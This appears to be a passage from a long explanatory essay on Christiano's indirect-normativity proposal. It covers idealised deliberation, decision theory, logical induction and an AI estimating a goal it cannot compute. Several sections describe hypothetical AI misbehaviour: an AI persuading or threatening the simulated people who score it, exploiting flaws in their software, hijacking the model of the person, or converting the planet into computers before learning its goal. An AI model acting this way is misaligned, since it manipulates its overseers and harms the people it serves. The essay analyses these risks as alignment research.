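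Someone replied to him that the people inside the deliberation can discuss the same failures, develop a theory of what might go wrong, quarantine parts of their project and examine them from outside. Any failure that somebody could fix by noticing it in a running system should then disappear as soon as they anticipate it.

Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these problems himself, but he didn't trust other people to notice them, even in ideal conditions, or to notice them before altering their own minds. A larger and more varied group would be more likely to notice them, but also more exposed to bad social dynamics. Another participant suggested that the designers only need to give the simulated people a core set of considerations from which the rest can follow, not a complete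 theory of values. Armstrong agreed, adding that a theory of values would be a direct way to settle some of those considerations. In practice, the designers could leave his warning about siren worlds in T's memory.

Armstrong thought people today are better placed to solve these problems than their simulated successors. His reasons were that we understand the pressures on us better than those on people in a simulation, and that we agree more with our present values than with whatever theirs might become. He would settle questions about values early and leave technical ones for later. But our present values include a wish to correct our present mistakes, and a theory we complete now could make some of those mistakes permanent.

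His argument is strongest against anyone who thinks that the output of the deliberation is good by definition. Christiano claimed only that his goal was "not terrible". But a U-maximizer would have no other standard, so if the deliberation went wrong, it would continue to pursue the result even though we could recognise that this was not what we wanted.

### Many possible idealisations

Even if nothing goes wrong, different environments could produce different values, and something has to determine which of them counts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this question in 2021, considering the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after some idealising process, such as learning all the relevant facts. If a robot had "maximise paperclips" written in a particular part of its program, its designers could easily check the process by making the robot more intelligent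 and confirming that this line hadn't changed. People's desires, habits and principles are tangled together, with no such line to check, and the idealising process is supposed to determine what their values are, so nobody can compare its result with an independent record.

Carlsmith imagines an idealised version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something it can't explain to him. It says the patterns are a little like happiness, but probably not conscious. It also tells him that he would be making a terrible mistake if he created a world of happy puppies instead. He can't tell whether it has understood something precious or has become an alien that began as him.

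Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would regard it as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. The designers of a deliberation have to decide whether to include this book in the library. They could count persuasion as brainwashing if the same method would have worked equally well for any other message, as a drug might. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing.

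Carlsmith considers several ways to pick out the right process and finds problems with each. Full information may not be enough, because the order in which someone learns things could affect the conclusions they reach, and because facts alone don't settle conflicts between basic values. The person's present opinions about how to reflect may conflict, and if those opinions determine the process, the person can never discover that the opinions were mistaken. Asking what the person would choose after idealisation is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. The idealised person's approval of the process isn't enough either, because someone whom a process had brainwashed into maximising paperclips would probably approve of it too.

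The design remains arbitrary however many resources the deliberation is given. A designer might specify ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking, since for any process he can describe, he can describe another that might correct its mistakes.

The choice would matter less if most reasonable processes led to similar conclusions. Some people argue that we should act as if they do, because we would lose a great deal by ignoring a shared answer and nothing by assuming one that doesn't exist. Gloor objects that this holds only for people who don't yet have firm convictions, since anyone who does could give up something worth defending for a more or less arbitrary result. Carlsmith thinks that partial agreement might be enough for some purposes. Hardly any plausible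 version of him would want to torture cats or devote the world to eating bricks, so he can count those as mistakes even if his idealised selves disagree about much else. Agreement of this kind could perhaps support a definition that only has to exclude disasters, but it isn't enough for one that ranks every possible action.

Carlsmith ends up treating his idealised selves as advisers. He imagines a civilisation of ghostly copies of himself who explore, build institutions and report what they have come to value. He would trust them readily at first, but less as they became harder to understand. He would have to decide for himself when to stop following them. A U-maximizer couldn't make that decision, because its goal is the result of whichever deliberation its designers specified.

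## How an AI's actions can affect a value fixed by mathematics

Even if the deliberation goes well and the people inside it submit exactly the number they should, it is not obvious how an AI could act on that number. In the definition Christiano published in 2012, U is the output of a program that takes no input, so its value is already fixed. An AI seems no more able to raise U than to make 7 × 8 larger than 56.

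But the AI's own choice is fixed in much the same way. If the AI is a deterministic program, its code and inputs already determine which action it will take, yet it still has to compare that action with alternatives that will never happen. Every deterministic agent faces this difficulty, whatever its goal. For U, the question is whether its value can depend on the AI's choice even though both are already fixed.

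### How U can depend on the AI's choice

The dependence comes from the simulated people, who can use T to see what the AI does before they choose a number. If they want it to replace itself with an agent of a different design, the two programs look like this in outline:

```
AI():                            # runs on Earth
    for each action a:
        estimate U(), supposing that AI() returns a
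    return the action with the highest estimate

U():                             # defined, but nobody runs it
    the people deliberate, find Earth and compute AI()
    return 1 if AI() is "replace yourself", otherwise 0
```

Each program refers to the other, but this doesn't create an endless loop, because the AI reasons about U's text for a while and then acts, without running U. AI() therefore finishes, and T has enough time to run it in full.

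Before deciding, the AI can work out that U is 1 if it replaces itself and 0 if it doesn't. Its choice is linked to the value of U without physically causing it, much as the results on two calculators of the same model are linked. If one shows 56 for 7 × 8, so does the other, although no signal passes between them.

The AI's decision theory, the rule it uses to compare options, determines whether it acts on this dependence. Causal decision theory compares the options' physical effects. Events on Earth have no physical effect on mathematics, so an AI using this theory would expect the same U from every action and have no reason to prefer one. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function. The agent considers what would be true if that function returned a given output everywhere it appears. Because the AI's function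 appears inside U, the AI's options lead to different values of U.

Reading "what would be true if" as the "if" of ordinary logic causes a problem, because there "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the AI proves that it won't replace itself. It can then prove "if I replace myself, U is 0", because the first half is false. If it relies on that statement, it keeps its present design, which makes the original proof correct. U is then 0, and the AI has lost a score of 1 without making a logical error. The designers could have the AI take any action that it proves it won't take, so that no sound proof of this kind could exist. But a real AI would mostly work with estimates, and it would need a way to estimate U for choices it is almost certain not to make. The 2012 definition leaves this to whoever designs the AI's decision theory.

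The dependence also requires the people to compute the same function that the AI is running. A comment on the essay *Can you control the past* shows that this condition can be hard to pin down, because a person's choice can determine which copies of them exist as well as what those copies do. It describes distant rooms numbered 1 to 5, where copies of one person write the same integer on blackboards. A room is occupied only if its number is within 1 of that integer. If the person chooses 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4, but if the person chooses 7, every room is empty.

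According to the same comment, an agent can lose control over some of its copies by thinking for too long. A predictor with a slow computer might follow only the first minute of someone's reasoning, so what the person concludes after an hour doesn't affect the prediction. People using T can follow the AI for as long as it thinks. But if they use a simplified model of the AI to save effort, the real AI's choice no longer determines what the model does, and an AI that realised this could ignore them.

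### Finding Earth from inside the definition

To find out what the AI will do, the people need its code and its observations. The designers could leave the code in T's memory, next to the recording. The observations are harder to get, because they depend on what happens on Earth after the recording ends, and the founder's memories stop there. The people would have to find laws of physics that lead to a planet containing the recording, then continue simulating that planet until somebody switches on the AI. If physics involves chance, the recording is compatible with many futures. In some, the AI starts a year later, and in others nobody builds it. The people therefore have to judge many versions of the AI and decide how much weight to give each one. If the versions that behave well have 90% of the weight, the people might submit 0.9.

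The designers never had to define "Earth", "this AI" or "replace yourself", but the simulated people have to find what these words refer to in a simulation whose physics may look nothing like the world they remember. They therefore face the diamond maximiser's problem in the designers' place. Unlike the designers, who can point at the AI in front of them, they have only a description of it, which might also fit similar AIs elsewhere.

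A mistake at this stage would be hard for anyone to notice. Suppose the people mistakenly choose a planet where the AI receives exactly the same observations as on ours, but where its actions have different consequences. Because the observations match, the AI acts the same way on both planets, and U rewards it for whatever is good for the chosen planet.

### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

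The AI can foresee that the people will simulate it, so it may wonder whether it is one of the simulated copies. This hardly matters if it uses UDT, because all the copies return the same action. But it matters a great deal under causal decision theory, because a copy running on T affects what the people see, and so affects the number they submit. If the AI thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it is such a copy, replacing itself raises its expected U by 0.001. Nothing offsets this gain, because the AI believes that a physical copy can't affect U at all.

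Even a causal reasoner could have a reason to comply if it suspected that it was part of the computation. This reason isn't dependable, since the AI would lose it if it found convincing evidence that it was the physical copy. The AI might also doubt that it could be part of a computation that nobody runs.

One participant in the 2012 discussion worried that the AI might suspect that a different simulator controls its surroundings. The AI seems to need an assumption like the universal prior to understand its surroundings well enough to build anything. That prior gives some weight to simulators with perverse motives, who might also try to capture H, and the AI could draw very different conclusions from what it sees. Simulators who haven't captured H can't reward the AI directly, because they control its surroundings but not the value of U. They could still mislead it about U, perhaps by showing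 it a false history of the human race.

One participant expected a properly formulated version of updateless decision theory (UDT) to avoid the problem, and thought that if it didn't, researchers would have to deal with the problem anyway. Another suggestion was to have the AI ask the hypothetical people which prior to use. Someone agreed, but said it was unclear what the prior should be a distribution over, or whether the AI should use probability distributions at all. The AI needs initial principles that are good enough to work until the people can correct them.

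### Whether the AI could steer the people who score it

If the people can steer the AI because they model it, their modelling may also allow the AI to steer them. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano had already considered an agent that realises others are trying to understand its behaviour and shapes its output accordingly.

A reader of the 2012 definition raised a similar worry about U. The people look at the AI before they submit a number, and the AI's choices determine what they see. It could therefore behave in whatever way would make them adopt a standard that is easy to meet. It might compose a persuasive argument, threaten to do something terrible on Earth unless they submit 1, or exploit a flaw in the software they use to watch it. The reader called this acausal control, meaning influence without any physical effect. On further thought, the reader considered the possibility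 of such control a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the people output.

The AI might even bypass the people. If the shortest program that accounts for the recording simulates our universe, the AI could take control of H itself by writing a copy of the recording, followed by "submit 1", in some easily described place.

One participant replied that the AI can't control people who don't listen to it. AI researchers call it "boxing" when they confine an AI so that it can't affect the outside world. Here the simulated people have to do the reverse and keep the outside AI from affecting their world. The early deliberation should take no input, and the people should treat the outer AI like any other program that is too dangerous to run.

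This seems right for the early stages, but the precaution is demanding. The people may look for colleagues by simulating planets like Earth, and any simulation of Earth that continues long enough will contain the AI. They would have to stop each of these simulations before the AI appears and watch for similar AIs on other planets. Even if they never run the AI, a founder who thinks "it will probably punish us if we are strict" lets the AI's policy influence the decision, to the extent that the guess is accurate.

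The people in the deliberation must eventually take the AI's behaviour into account. Otherwise U doesn't depend on that behaviour, and the AI has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Another participant said that the people let the AI into the deliberation once they are powerful enough, because this is how they control it.

The participant who had proposed keeping the AI out still wanted to prevent it from ever controlling the researchers who decide how to define the value of U, though it should control the value itself, since this is the point of the scheme. For example, the researchers could write a scoring program before looking at the AI, then have T run the program and submit the result with nobody watching. The AI's behaviour would change the score, but the AI would have no opportunity to persuade anyone.

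Someone else regarded this distinction as a safety heuristic that the researchers might modify or discard once they understood enough theory. For example, they would probably want to predict how the AI would respond to several scoring programs before choosing one, because a program written without such predictions is likely to have loopholes. But each accurate prediction gives the AI's policy some influence over the choice.

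The AI's incentive to manipulate the people deliberating depends on what they ask for. They lose nothing by giving a high score, and a high score is the AI's only goal, so the two sides need not be in conflict. Suppose the people offer a score of 1 if the AI hands control to a safer successor, which it can do 99% of the time. A trick would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to be worth trying. Now suppose they score how well the next billion years go, and the AI expects its best honest effort to earn 0.6. A trick that produces a score of 1 and works 70% of the time is then the better plan. Modest requests are therefore safer, although they leave more for the successor to do.

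### A trade between the AI and the people who score it

One participant suggested seeing the arrangement as a trade. The AI cares only about the result of one computation, and the people in that computation care about Earth but have no direct power over it. The hope is that the AI uses its power on Earth to make it a very good place and the people submit a high number in return. Decision theorists call this acausal trade because the parties never communicate and each must rely on predicting the other.

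In earlier discussions of acausal trade, humans stood to gain much less. In the imagined scenario, a hostile AI has taken over its world and wants, say, paperclips. A friendly AI in another possible world offers to make some paperclips in its own world if the hostile AI spares the humans. The hostile AI can't turn any star it leaves to humans into paperclips, so the humans would get a small share at best. A U-maximizer has no competing use for Earth, so the simulated people could ask for nearly everything and the AI would lose nothing by agreeing. The participant called a system of this kind "Instrumentally Friendly AI" and thought people might want to build one deliberately, choosing its goal and decision procedure to make the trade favourable.

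Such an AI doesn't share human values. It looks after Earth only because it expects a reward, and it would stop if it became convinced that the people would submit the same number whatever it did. The people therefore have to reward it even though, once they see a flourishing Earth, doing so may seem pointless. If the AI had predicted that they wouldn't reward it, it would not have made Earth flourish. Giving the reward should be easy, since it requires no sacrifice. A more serious concern is that the AI will trade with whoever determines U. If the simulated people want Earth's resources for themselves, or if simulators have taken control of H, the AI will give them what they ask for.

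Another proposal in the discussion was to build an AI that runs the people's program for N steps and then yields control to whatever the program has become. The people would then act on the world themselves, so they would not need a trade. But the designers would have to explain to the AI what "control" of the physical world means, and the AI might do great damage while gathering the resources to run the program. Christiano thought his own definition was the default way to try to implement this idea.

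### Scoring actions instead

*Indirect decision theory*, Christiano's later essay on Arbital, avoids the puzzle about a fixed number by using a function U′ that scores actions. Every value of U′ is fixed, but different actions have different values. The AI can compare U′(a) with U′(b), just as a student can compare a formula's values at x = 1 and x = 2, without supposing that a fixed number could have been different. QACI also scores actions, so it avoids the puzzle in the same way.

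An agent is usually meant to maximise E[U(w) | do(a)], the expected utility of the world w given that the agent does a. Causal decision theory and updateless decision theory (UDT) interpret "do(a)" differently. With U′, the designers can postpone choosing between them, because the reflecting person can judge each action by whatever theory they eventually accept. Until then, the AI acts on its best guess about that person's judgement.

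Christiano admits that this feels like a bit of a cheat, but he thinks it isn't one. A successful AI must still be able to reason about the consequences of its actions, whatever definition the designers choose. But this approach lets them avoid committing to a theory of expected utility that might be wrong.

The grounding problem remains. To the AI, an action may be just a string of bits sent to a motor or a network. What those bits do depends on where the AI is, so the reflecting person has to find Earth, as the people in the 2012 definition do. The person may also have to predict the AI. The score for buying a laboratory, for example, depends on what the AI later does there, which again gives the AI a way to influence the person's judgement. This problem is smaller for an action that is complete in itself, such as printing a proof.

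Christiano's main doubt was about how the AI would work internally. He thought a superintelligent system was unlikely to simply score every possible action and take the best one. It might also have to think about how to think, and nobody could say much about how its parts would fit together. "Maximise the expected utility of the world" might be a very useful principle for organising such a system, and he didn't know whether maximising the expected value of U′ could replace it. He considered this the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker one than people often assume, and he thought designers might be able to leave the subject to the AI.

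## Acting on a definition that cannot be computed

An AI that ranks its actions by expected U has to estimate U without running the deliberation. Christiano claimed in 2012 that a U-maximizer can have well-founded beliefs about which actions are good according to U, even though it cannot know exactly what U is. For example, we haven't run the deliberation, but we suspect that the people in it would give a low score to an AI that tortures humans. If the AI can carry out any reasoning that we can, it will suspect this too and avoid torture.

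The whole proposal depends on this claim, because even a perfectly specified U can't guide an AI that has no idea what it is.

### Where our own confidence comes from

A person who concludes that torture would lead to a low U may not notice the steps in their reasoning. The designers scanned somebody, say Alice, and the shortest program that accounts for the scan probably behaves like her. Alice hates torture, as most people do, and will probably still hate it after long reflection. She and her colleagues will find Earth in a simulation, see what the AI has done and submit a low number.

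Most of these steps rely on facts we learned by living among other people, and the formula for U doesn't include those facts. The formula consists of recorded bits, a description of an ideal computer and a few lines that connect the two. Nothing in it identifies the bits as a record of a human being, so an AI could read every symbol correctly without knowing that the formula describes a person.

Christiano thought the AI would have to understand, at least roughly, what is going on in the definition, perhaps by watching people or asking them. He added that this assumes the process works for the reasons we believe it does. Suppose that simulators in another universe have taken control of H, the model of the person. Our reasons for expecting a low score would then not apply to the real U. An AI that is better at mathematics than we are might discover whose judgement U really reflects, while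 a weaker AI would go on treating it as Alice's. Being better at estimating U therefore makes an AI safer only if the definition is sound.

### Prices for unproved statements

To act on beliefs of this kind, the AI needs probabilities for mathematical statements such as "U is above 0.5 if the AI protects people". Ordinary probability theory can't provide them because it doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. If the axioms of mathematics imply that U is 0.9, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

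*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same problem with a digit of π. A reasoner could aim to be consistent only with the implications it has already proved, but it would still need a way to choose probabilities before it finds a proof. Soares and Fallenstein had listed the choice of starting probabilities as an open problem and discussed three candidates. Mathematicians had shown that no computer could approximate one of them, though it was otherwise desirable, and neither of the other two seemed fully satisfactory.

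Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which a reasoner's beliefs are prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and has to buy and sell at those prices. A slow deductive process adds theorems to a list. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

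A trader is a rule that sets what to buy and sell each day based on the history of prices. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked no more than $50 and then gains another 50 cents every day forever, so it exploits the market.

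In the exact condition, a "world" is a way of labelling every statement true or false. At the end of each day, we value the trader's holdings in every world that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the market if its losses in these worlds never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

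The paper also gives an algorithm that produces such a market. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each day, take more of the possible traders into account, and scale down their orders so that none can lose more than a fixed budget.
2. Merge their orders into those of one large trader.
3. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

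The large trader's daily gains add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., so it never makes more than a dollar. The search succeeds because traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, some statements, such as "my price is below 50 cents", could have no stable price. This statement is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders would buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they would sell it. A trader who has to change smoothly from buying to selling must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

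Several properties follow from the single requirement that nobody can exploit the market. The prices converge to a consistent set of probabilities. A logical inductor also learns patterns among mathematical truths, often long before it could check the individual cases. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later considering that statement more than 95% likely, is at least 95%.

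A U-maximizer needs similar abilities. It has to assign sensible probabilities to the possible results of a computation it cannot run, and to recognise that more thought would make those probabilities more accurate.

### One computation at one moment

The guarantees hold in the limit or across an endless sequence of statements, but a U-maximizer has to make a decision about one statement on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not stop a market from being a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a finite amount in that time. Replacing a logical inductor's first trillion days of prices with nonsense would therefore still leave a logical inductor. If the AI has to act before the trillionth day, the criterion places no restriction on what it believes about U.

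Kosoy noticed the same weakness in optimal predictors, her own tool for logical uncertainty. Their definition concerns only long-run behaviour, so she suspected that the choice of starting probabilities could produce almost any behaviour in the short run. She saw this as a possible model of human error. In her example, a person with poor starting probabilities and no time to think chooses a homeopathic remedy, but might have chosen conventional medicine with time to deliberate. A U-maximizer with equally poor starting probabilities could choose just as badly while satisfying every long-run guarantee.

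The sequence guarantees don't help much either, because U doesn't belong to any natural sequence. A reasoner can learn the frequency of sevens in π by making predictions about the early digits and checking how often it is right. To practice similarly for U, an AI would need many other deliberations whose results it could find out. It could invent small ones, with a few lines of recorded text instead of a brain scan and a few exchanges instead of thousands of years. But what it learned from these might not apply to a deliberation in which the founder builds a research community and rewrites ethics.

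The bets on U might also never pay off. The definition uses the shortest program that accounts for the recording. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a length beyond which no program can be proved to be the shortest for its output. A model of a brain would be far longer than this, so in general no proof would ever confirm that the AI had found the right H. The deductive process might then run forever without producing a theorem about U. The price of "U is above 0.5" would still converge, but no theorem would have moved it towards the truth. The designers could avoid this by limiting the running time of the programs in the search, which makes the shortest one computable in principle, though not in practice.

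Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of how to manage logical uncertainty, because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast its beliefs improve. It has the first 12 of the 17 properties they collected as marks of good reasoning. Among those it lacks is the ability to concentrate on claims that matter for a decision. It assigns probabilities to statements about prime numbers and statements about U without prioritizing either, whereas a U-maximizer with limited hardware should spend nearly all its effort on U.

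Another property on the list is giving reasonable answers about mathematically impossible situations, such as a deterministic AI taking an action other than the one it will take. The paper calls its own method's performance on such questions interesting but unclear.

### Estimates that start from independence

A different line of research tries to estimate a quantity from its structure, without relying on a record of past successes. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study the informal arguments that mathematicians use to make best guesses about quantities they can't calculate. A common ingredient is to assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Under this assumption, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

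```
E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]        # the default, until someone finds a connection
```

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), mentions a famous example, Erdős and Ulam's argument for Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A simple version of the argument treats aⁿ + bⁿ as a random number of about the right size. If the larger of a and b is x, there are about x choices for the smaller, and roughly one number in n·x^(n−1) is an nth power. The expected number of solutions for each x is therefore about 1/(n·x^(n−2)).

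For fourth powers, this gives a quarter of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which is less than half a solution in total and agrees with the theorem. For cubes, it gives a third of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + .... This sum grows without limit, so we would expect infinitely many solutions, but there are none. Cubes have additional structure that the assumption of independence leaves out, and a reasoner who doesn't find it will be confidently wrong.

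For a U-maximizer, the corresponding default would be to assume that the number the people submit is unrelated to the AI's actions. Every action then has the same expected U, so the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. To do better, it must find an argument that links a particular action to a particular score. In the case of torture, that argument depends on the fact that H is a model of a person, so the AI has to learn this fact.

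Christiano and colleagues introduced the heuristic estimator, an algorithm that would take such arguments as input and revise its estimate accordingly. They listed conditions it should satisfy but did not know how to generalise the default guess to arbitrary partial information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that few others have tried to formalise this kind of reasoning. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors easily. It also discusses a "no-coincidence principle", that every mathematical expression has some heuristic argument that adequately explains it. If that is true, such an argument exists for U, but it could be much too long for an AI to find.

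By the autumn of 2026, the theory had not produced a standard method for assigning probabilities to statements an agent hasn't proved. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written to interest mathematicians in the field, still calls logical induction "one answer" to the problem. In its example, an agent bets on whether another program will cooperate and updates its confidence while a search for a proof continues. This case is easier than U if the other program is small enough for the agent to study and the agent soon sees whether it cooperates.

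### A recording behind a hash

Wei Dai argued that an AI might know less about U than we do even if it were an excellent mathematician. He imagined replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash of the data, the kind of random-looking string that QACI uses in its signatures. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from such a string except by guessing. The new definition would begin like this:

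```
fingerprint = hash of the brain data      # the only data in the definition
recording   = the string whose hash is fingerprint
              # defined by trying every possible string
H           = the shortest program that accounts for recording
```

As long as no other string has the same hash, this defines the same recording as before, and so the same H and U. Similarly, "the even number between 55 and 57" still defines the number 56. We can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because we know whose brain the designers scanned. But the AI can't work this out from the definition unless it can break the hash. Wei Dai concluded that we can't safely assume that the AI can carry out all the reasoning that we can.

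The hash has to be long, because an ordinary 256-bit hash would match an astronomical number of terabyte-sized strings, and the search would almost certainly stop at the wrong one. In a variant of this scheme, a secret key of 256 random bits is enough to hide everything that the AI could have learned from the recording. The designers encrypt the recording with the key, then include the encrypted recording and a 512-bit hash of the key in the definition. The definition specifies a search through the possible keys until one matches the hash. There are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. A computer that tested 10^30 keys a second, far faster than any existing machine, would need more than 10^39 years to try them all.

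This contrived example separates two sources of knowledge about U: the text of the definition and the history of how people wrote it. We rely almost entirely on the history, since none of us could look at a terabyte of raw scanner data and see that the person scanned disapproves of torture. Wei Dai suspected that an AI couldn't either, at least at first. He found it implausible that the AI could form a usable model of a person from the unhashed scan with the computing power it was likely to start with, though he had no strong argument that this was impossible. He guessed that this starting power might be up to a hundred times what an ordinary brain emulation would need.

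QACI's signatures raise a similar difficulty, because the AI would have to form beliefs about signed answers without being able to check a signature.

### Borrowing people's models of people

Christiano's proposal allowed for an AI that cannot do this reasoning itself. Such an AI might notice that humans are very good at predicting other humans. It could use people's models of each other, either by imitating how they reason or by asking them.

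Wei Dai replied that an AI can't imitate human reasoning until it has a usable model of a human, which it lacks. He also didn't see what a U-maximizer could usefully ask its designers, or how they could answer when they don't know how to formalise what "torture" means.

The two sides make different assumptions about how facts in the world can bear on mathematics. In everyday life, such facts are often evidence for mathematical claims. Suppose a friend publishes the hash of a text and mentions that the text is her recipe for onion soup. You can be nearly certain that the text with this hash contains the word "onion". This is a purely mathematical claim, since the hash function alone determines which text matches. You believe it because you know your friend, even though no feasible calculation could confirm it.

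An AI could learn to reason this way too, by observing that people who publish a hash and later reveal the text have usually told the truth about it. It could then trust the designers when they say that the hidden recording is a scan of Alice. Wei Dai's example is therefore a strong objection if the AI learns about U only by studying the formula, but a much weaker one if the AI treats people's behaviour and testimony as evidence about what the formula describes.

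But the theory needed to build an AI that can do this is incomplete. Garrabrant and colleagues deal only with uncertainty about mathematics, deliberately leaving aside uncertainty about the physical world. A U-maximizer must handle both at once. Christiano himself called it "sketchy" for an AI to observe the world and draw mathematical inferences from the assumption that its environment comes from the universal prior. Such an AI might see a scanner record Alice's brain and conclude that short programs that output the recording work by simulating Alice. Taken literally, the same reasoning could lead it to a program that simulates the whole universe, which is one of the wrong candidates for H.

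Wei Dai's question about what to ask is somewhat less of a problem now than it was in 2012, when the discussion imagined an AI that started from a formal goal and had no human language. Current language models can discuss torture in plain English without a formal definition of it, although how well they predict people's judgements has to be measured.

However well the AI understands language, asking people can only tell it what they expect the deliberation to conclude. They can probably guess well enough what it would conclude about torture. They would be much less sure whether a civilisation of simulated philosophers would want the AI to spread life to other galaxies, or which of two complicated designs the philosophers would want it to adopt as its successor.

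The grounding problem also returns in another form. To borrow people's models or ask them questions, the AI has to find people in its own model of the world and understand that the bits in the formula came from one of them. Its conclusions about both are now beliefs instead of parts of its goal, which is an improvement. If the AI mistakes a shop dummy for a person, more evidence can correct it. Unlike an AI whose goal refers to shop dummies, it also has a reason to want the correction, because the mistake makes its estimate of U worse.

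### What counts as a good approximation

Kosoy thought that using an AI to predict the results of very long human deliberation was worth exploring. But she also thought that exact predictions might be infeasible, and that it is hard to specify what makes an approximate prediction valid without some other solution to the problem of specifying goals.

Similarity of text is a poor standard for judging a model of Alice. If a model gets 999 of every 1,000 keystrokes right, the computer still shows a different screen after the first wrong one, and the rest of the exchange may have little in common with the one that defines U. Another model might get almost every keystroke wrong and still arrive at the right final number. A better standard would count only the errors that matter, but the designers chose an indirect goal because they couldn't say what matters.

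Christiano answered that nobody has to define a valid approximation. The designers define U as the output of the deliberation, then build a system that maximises the expected value of U given its uncertainty about U. The system doesn't have to predict the deliberation itself. On this view, a mistake about the deliberation matters only if it changes which action has the highest expected value of U.

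This removes the need to compare one deliberation with another, but it makes the AI's choices depend entirely on its probabilities. It is unclear what would make those probabilities right. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain can check how often it rained after similar announcements, but the result of the deliberation is a single mathematical fact that no one will ever check. Two U-maximizers with the same goal and evidence but different starting probabilities might choose opposite actions, and neither could show by calculation that the other was wrong.

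In the same exchange, another participant pointed out that a somewhat mistaken prior can be good enough for short-term predictions of human behaviour, because engineers can test those predictions against reality, but that they can't test a procedure for working out a person's values in this way. The objection was to Kosoy's plan to infer values directly, but it also applies to predicting the end of a million-year deliberation. An AI could practise predicting what Alice will say tomorrow, or after a month's thought, but would have to extrapolate from there to the end of the deliberation.

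### Choosing before the goal is clear

An invented example shows how these probabilities affect a decision. Suppose a U-maximizer is choosing between two options. In option A, it turns the planet into computers to find out more about U, then does whatever U rewards. In option B, it protects the people on the planet and asks them what they think U would reward.

If U values living people, option A scores only 0.2, because the AI learns this after the people are gone. Option B scores 0.9. If U doesn't value living people, option A scores 1.0. Option B then scores 0.8, because the AI has spent time and resources on something that didn't matter. Let p be the probability, according to the AI, that U values living people:

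```
expected U of A = 0.2p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1.0 − 0.8p
expected U of B = 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p

B is better when 0.9p > 0.2, which means p > 0.22 or so
```

| Probability that U values living people | Expected U of A | Expected U of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.81 | Turn the planet into computers |
| 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.82 | About equal |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.90 | Protect people and ask them |

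An AI that understands where the recording came from might have a p of 0.95, and it would strongly favor protecting people. An AI that sees only an encrypted file and some instructions might have a p of 0.1, and it would destroy the people it was meant to serve, even though it has the same goal and its arithmetic is correct. Neither belief violates the logical induction criterion, which doesn't restrict beliefs on any particular day.

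One participant in the 2012 discussion feared a destructive phase of this kind in "eventually-Friendly" AIs, whose goals are correct but so complicated that the AIs begin with great logical uncertainty about them. Such an AI might start by pursuing whatever is useful for almost any goal, typically resources and computing power, even when this works against what it later discovers its goal to be. As Soares and Fallenstein note, an agent can achieve nearly any goal better with more resources, so it can want them while knowing very little about its goal. The participant also worried that the AI might never leave this phase, because U is so hard to work out, and could then use up the universe without producing anything of value.

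Wei Dai pointed out that other proposals carry the same risk, since an AI whose goal was Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would also begin with a definition it couldn't evaluate. The participant agreed but thought Christiano's version was more exposed. Designers who had solved more of the problem would understand something about human values when they switched the AI on, and this might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. In Christiano's proposal, that understanding comes only from the output of the deliberation, so the AI has no moral guidance before then. The participant saw this as a reason to study how to confine an AI safely during its early period.

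Wei Dai was less worried about destruction. He argued that if the AI can work out that taking over our world would be the best way to raise U, it can probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. He was more concerned that an AI starting with a realistic amount of computing power wouldn't be able to do anything.

His argument has some force when U is a single number, which depends on events on Earth only through the judgement of the people who submit it. An AI that doesn't know about this dependence has no reason to seize anything, since no action seems to affect U. If it does know, it understands that people will judge its behaviour, and it could reasonably guess that they would object to the destruction of their planet.

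But an AI could be between these two states of knowledge. It might know that U depends somehow on its actions, and that more computing power would help it find out how, but know little about the people who submit the number. Option A would appeal to this kind of AI. The argument also gives less protection when the goal is a function that scores actions, as in QACI, because the AI can see from the form of the goal that its choice matters before it knows which actions the function scores highly.

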